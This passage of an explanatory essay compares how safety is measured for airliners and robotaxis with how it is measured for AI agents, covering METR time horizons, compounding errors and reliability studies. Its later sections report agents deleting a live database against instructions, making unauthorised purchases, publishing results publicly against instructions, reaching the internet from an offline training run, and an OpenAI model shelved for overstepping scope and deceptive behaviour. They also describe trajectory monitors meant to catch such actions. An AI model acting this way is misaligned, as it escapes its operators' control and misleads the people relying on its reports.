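Every airliner flight has at least two trained pilots, so these rates measure the crew and the aircraft together and can't show how often fly-by-wire software would fail without pilots. Rates for cars with safety drivers have the same limitation. Airlines also make most of their flights with a few aircraft types, which accumulate millions of flights while their software changes slowly. A robotaxi company may replace its software before one version has driven a million miles.

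Because accidents are rare, airlines can also study much more common events by checking flight recorder data from ordinary flights for late braking, steep descents or rushed approaches. Weener describes one airline that checked 2,100 flights and found 265 approaches outside its limits, or about one flight in eight. At 1.5 hull losses per million flights, the airline would have needed, on average, more than 300 samples of that size to see one hull loss. Like disengagements, these events give a usable rate quickly, but they predict accidents only to the extent that they share causes with them.

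This monitoring was still in limited use in 1992, but international standards have required it for large airliners since 2005. Weener warned that the programmes would fail unless airlines kept managers from using the data to punish pilots. The United States has also run a confidential reporting system through NASA since 1976. The system publishes reports without names so that crews at one airline can learn from mistakes at another. Countries investigate serious accidents under common international rules and normally publish the results. The manufacturer's country takes part in these investigations.

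These arrangements still depend on someone writing down the right facts. The Lion Air aircraft had the same false readings on its previous flight, and that crew regained control by switching off the electric trim. Their entry in the maintenance log left out that step and the continuous stall warning, so the next crew did not know what had happened. Boeing had discovered in 2017 that the alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, but it did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the crash.

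Companies that develop automated cars share less safety information than the aviation industry does. They report crashes to NHTSA, but they do not have to publish sensor data or near misses. When Waymo corrects a fault across its fleet, its competitors may still have to discover the same fault in their own cars.

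## AI agents that act on live computer systems

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as editing code, updating a database or issuing a refund. It is a machine-learned control system, though it fits that description more loosely than the systems that run cars or industrial plants. The best agents can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, but they are dependable only on much shorter ones. Companies also replace each model before it has a long service record. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for October, whereas airlines use much the same control software for years.

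### Where the comparison with cars and plants breaks down

A robotaxi company can describe its operating domain in streets, speeds and weather, but a general-purpose agent's domain covers whatever its users request and every system its tools can reach. Its failures are also harder to define, because deleting a file may be what one user wants and a disaster for another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase that its user had not authorised.

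Most agent failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic, so the total number of failures is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophic one. Pan and colleagues recommend examining an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final result, and testing whether operators can recover from its errors and keep control of it. Plant engineers can stop a controller from setting a chiller below a fixed temperature, but nobody can write a comparable limit for every file an agent might need to change.

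AI agents are easier to test than self-driving cars in one respect. Testers can give an agent the same task many times in an isolated copy of a computer system, whereas traffic conditions differ each time a car crosses a junction.

In many uses, a person also reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants are widely used despite their errors because of this review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may help a programmer who checks its code, but would be unacceptable if it issued refunds by itself. Like a safety driver, the reviewer catches errors, which makes it hard to tell how often the system would fail alone.

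### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

To measure agents' abilities, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records their times and has agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

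| Model, both from Anthropic | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours | at least 5 |

The Opus figures are METR's original estimates. METR (2026) revised its estimates somewhat when it adopted a larger set of tasks, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. The three-hour figure comes from a weak secondary source, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

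An agent with a 50% success rate could be failing the same half of its tasks every time, or failing each task on half its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 did some of both when METR tested it on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Users can learn to avoid tasks that always fail, but they can't tell in advance which attempt at a mixed task will go wrong. METR normally runs each task six times, which is too few to establish that an agent always succeeds or always fails. Six successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 39%.

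*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate, have doubled about every four months. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. At that pace, the 80% horizon would take about 14 months to grow from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, the length of tasks that Opus 4.5 completed half the time. New models would then complete tasks of that length four times in five.

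METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Its method assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/T)^k)

where T is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.58, which would put its 99% horizon at roughly seven seconds. Stretching seven seconds to 4 hours 49 minutes would take 11 doublings, or almost four years. This is only an illustration, since it extends the curve far beyond the tasks METR used, but it shows how much longer the wait could be for someone who needs 99% success.

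Task difficulty for AI models may not rise steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. An agent's success rate would barely change across that range, so a small error in measuring it could greatly shift an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Difficulty climbs again above 30 minutes, which makes the growth from 27 minutes to three hours more impressive than the same multiple would be for shorter tasks.

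### How errors compound over a long task

Long tasks are hard partly because they have more steps at which an agent can fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never corrects an error, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

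To complete a 100-step task half the time, an agent can make errors on at most 0.69% of steps. For 80% success, the error rate has to fall to 0.22%, about a third of that. For 99% success, it has to fall another 22-fold, to 0.01%.

Long tasks can be easier or harder for real agents than the table suggests. Agents can test their work and repair mistakes, which makes success more likely. But an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still produce the wrong result.

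Compounding also explains only part of the gap between METR's two horizons. If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes METR reported. The rest of the gap probably arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and some short ones are beyond the model. GPT-5's results suggest this, since it consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others.

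### Whether reliability keeps up with ability

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents using these models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks in which an earlier study had found errors.

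Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

| Quality | What the researchers checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task ended the same way | Low in every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones |
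| Robustness | Whether success fell when wording, formats or tools changed | Most models coped with tool faults and new formats, but rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matched its results | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often and how badly agents broke rules on τ-bench | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

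A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40 has a consistency of 1. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each task has the same average accuracy but a consistency of 0.04.

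Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. This is compatible with METR's finding that the 80% horizon grows about as fast as the 50% horizon, because METR measures how long a task can get before success drops below 80%, whereas Rabanser and colleagues measure how erratic an agent is at tasks of fixed difficulty. For example, an agent that goes from 30% to 70% success on every task is just as erratic as before.

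One objection is that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so a separate measure is unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it. Their study has more serious limits. They used only two benchmarks, ran each with a single set of supporting software and relied on a language model to judge rule violations. They also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The newest models they tested predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

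Tests with clear right answers may also overstate agents' abilities. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that progress on checkable tasks remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

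In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the 80% horizon on real research work is much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that between June and October it grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart. This evidence is valuable because it comes from actual use, but it may understate progress if staff gave newer models harder and vaguer tasks, just as moving robotaxis to busier streets can hide improvement. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so the gap Naam describes is plausible, though its size is uncertain.

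### Six months in service

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and set 14 October for its removal from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to El Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026), giving it 174 days in those products. Codex users who signed in through ChatGPT had to change any agent, scheduled task or script that named the model. OpenAI had already withdrawn the GPT-5.4 models from Codex at the end of August. Developers who pay for access through OpenAI's API could keep GPT-5.5, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, so a business that values a long track record can sometimes keep using an old model.

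A business that gave its agent 50 tasks a day for 174 days would have assigned it 8,700 tasks. If none had failed seriously, the 95% upper limit on the serious failure rate would be about one in 2,900. That is good enough for drafting reports but poor for an agent that can delete a database. OpenAI's customers together must run far more tasks than that, so the bigger problem is counting failures. Customers define failure differently, may not notice a failure and have no duty to report it.

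An operator that switches to a new model can keep its tests, monitoring, access limits and trained staff. As with robotaxi software, it can assume the old model's failure rate still applies only to the extent that it has grounds to believe the new model is no worse. Comparing models also becomes harder over time. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

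### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work by itself for very long periods took unauthorised actions while a small number of staff were using it under monitoring. The company's existing tests had not revealed these actions. In one case the model published its results on a public site, although its instructions allowed it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access to the model.

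The company turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for a person to check. Checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each action may look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would not approve.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, this test used failures that the engineers had already studied. The weeks of limited use add some evidence, but OpenAI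 did not report how many tasks the model had done, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

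This was a regression in a model that was otherwise more capable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. An agent that stops at every obstacle rarely exceeds its authority but leaves work undone. A test of task completion alone would have favoured the new model. To its credit, OpenAI found the problem before release, but press accounts of the decision give no figure for the standard the model failed to meet.

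In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The model involved in the incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

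OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

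On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for the hardest projects. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by the company's figures, it scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Neither figure measures whether the model stays within its authorised scope, the concern that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. If OpenAI replaces GPT-6.2 Astra as quickly as it did GPT-5.5, users will have about six months to learn whether the model stays within that scope.
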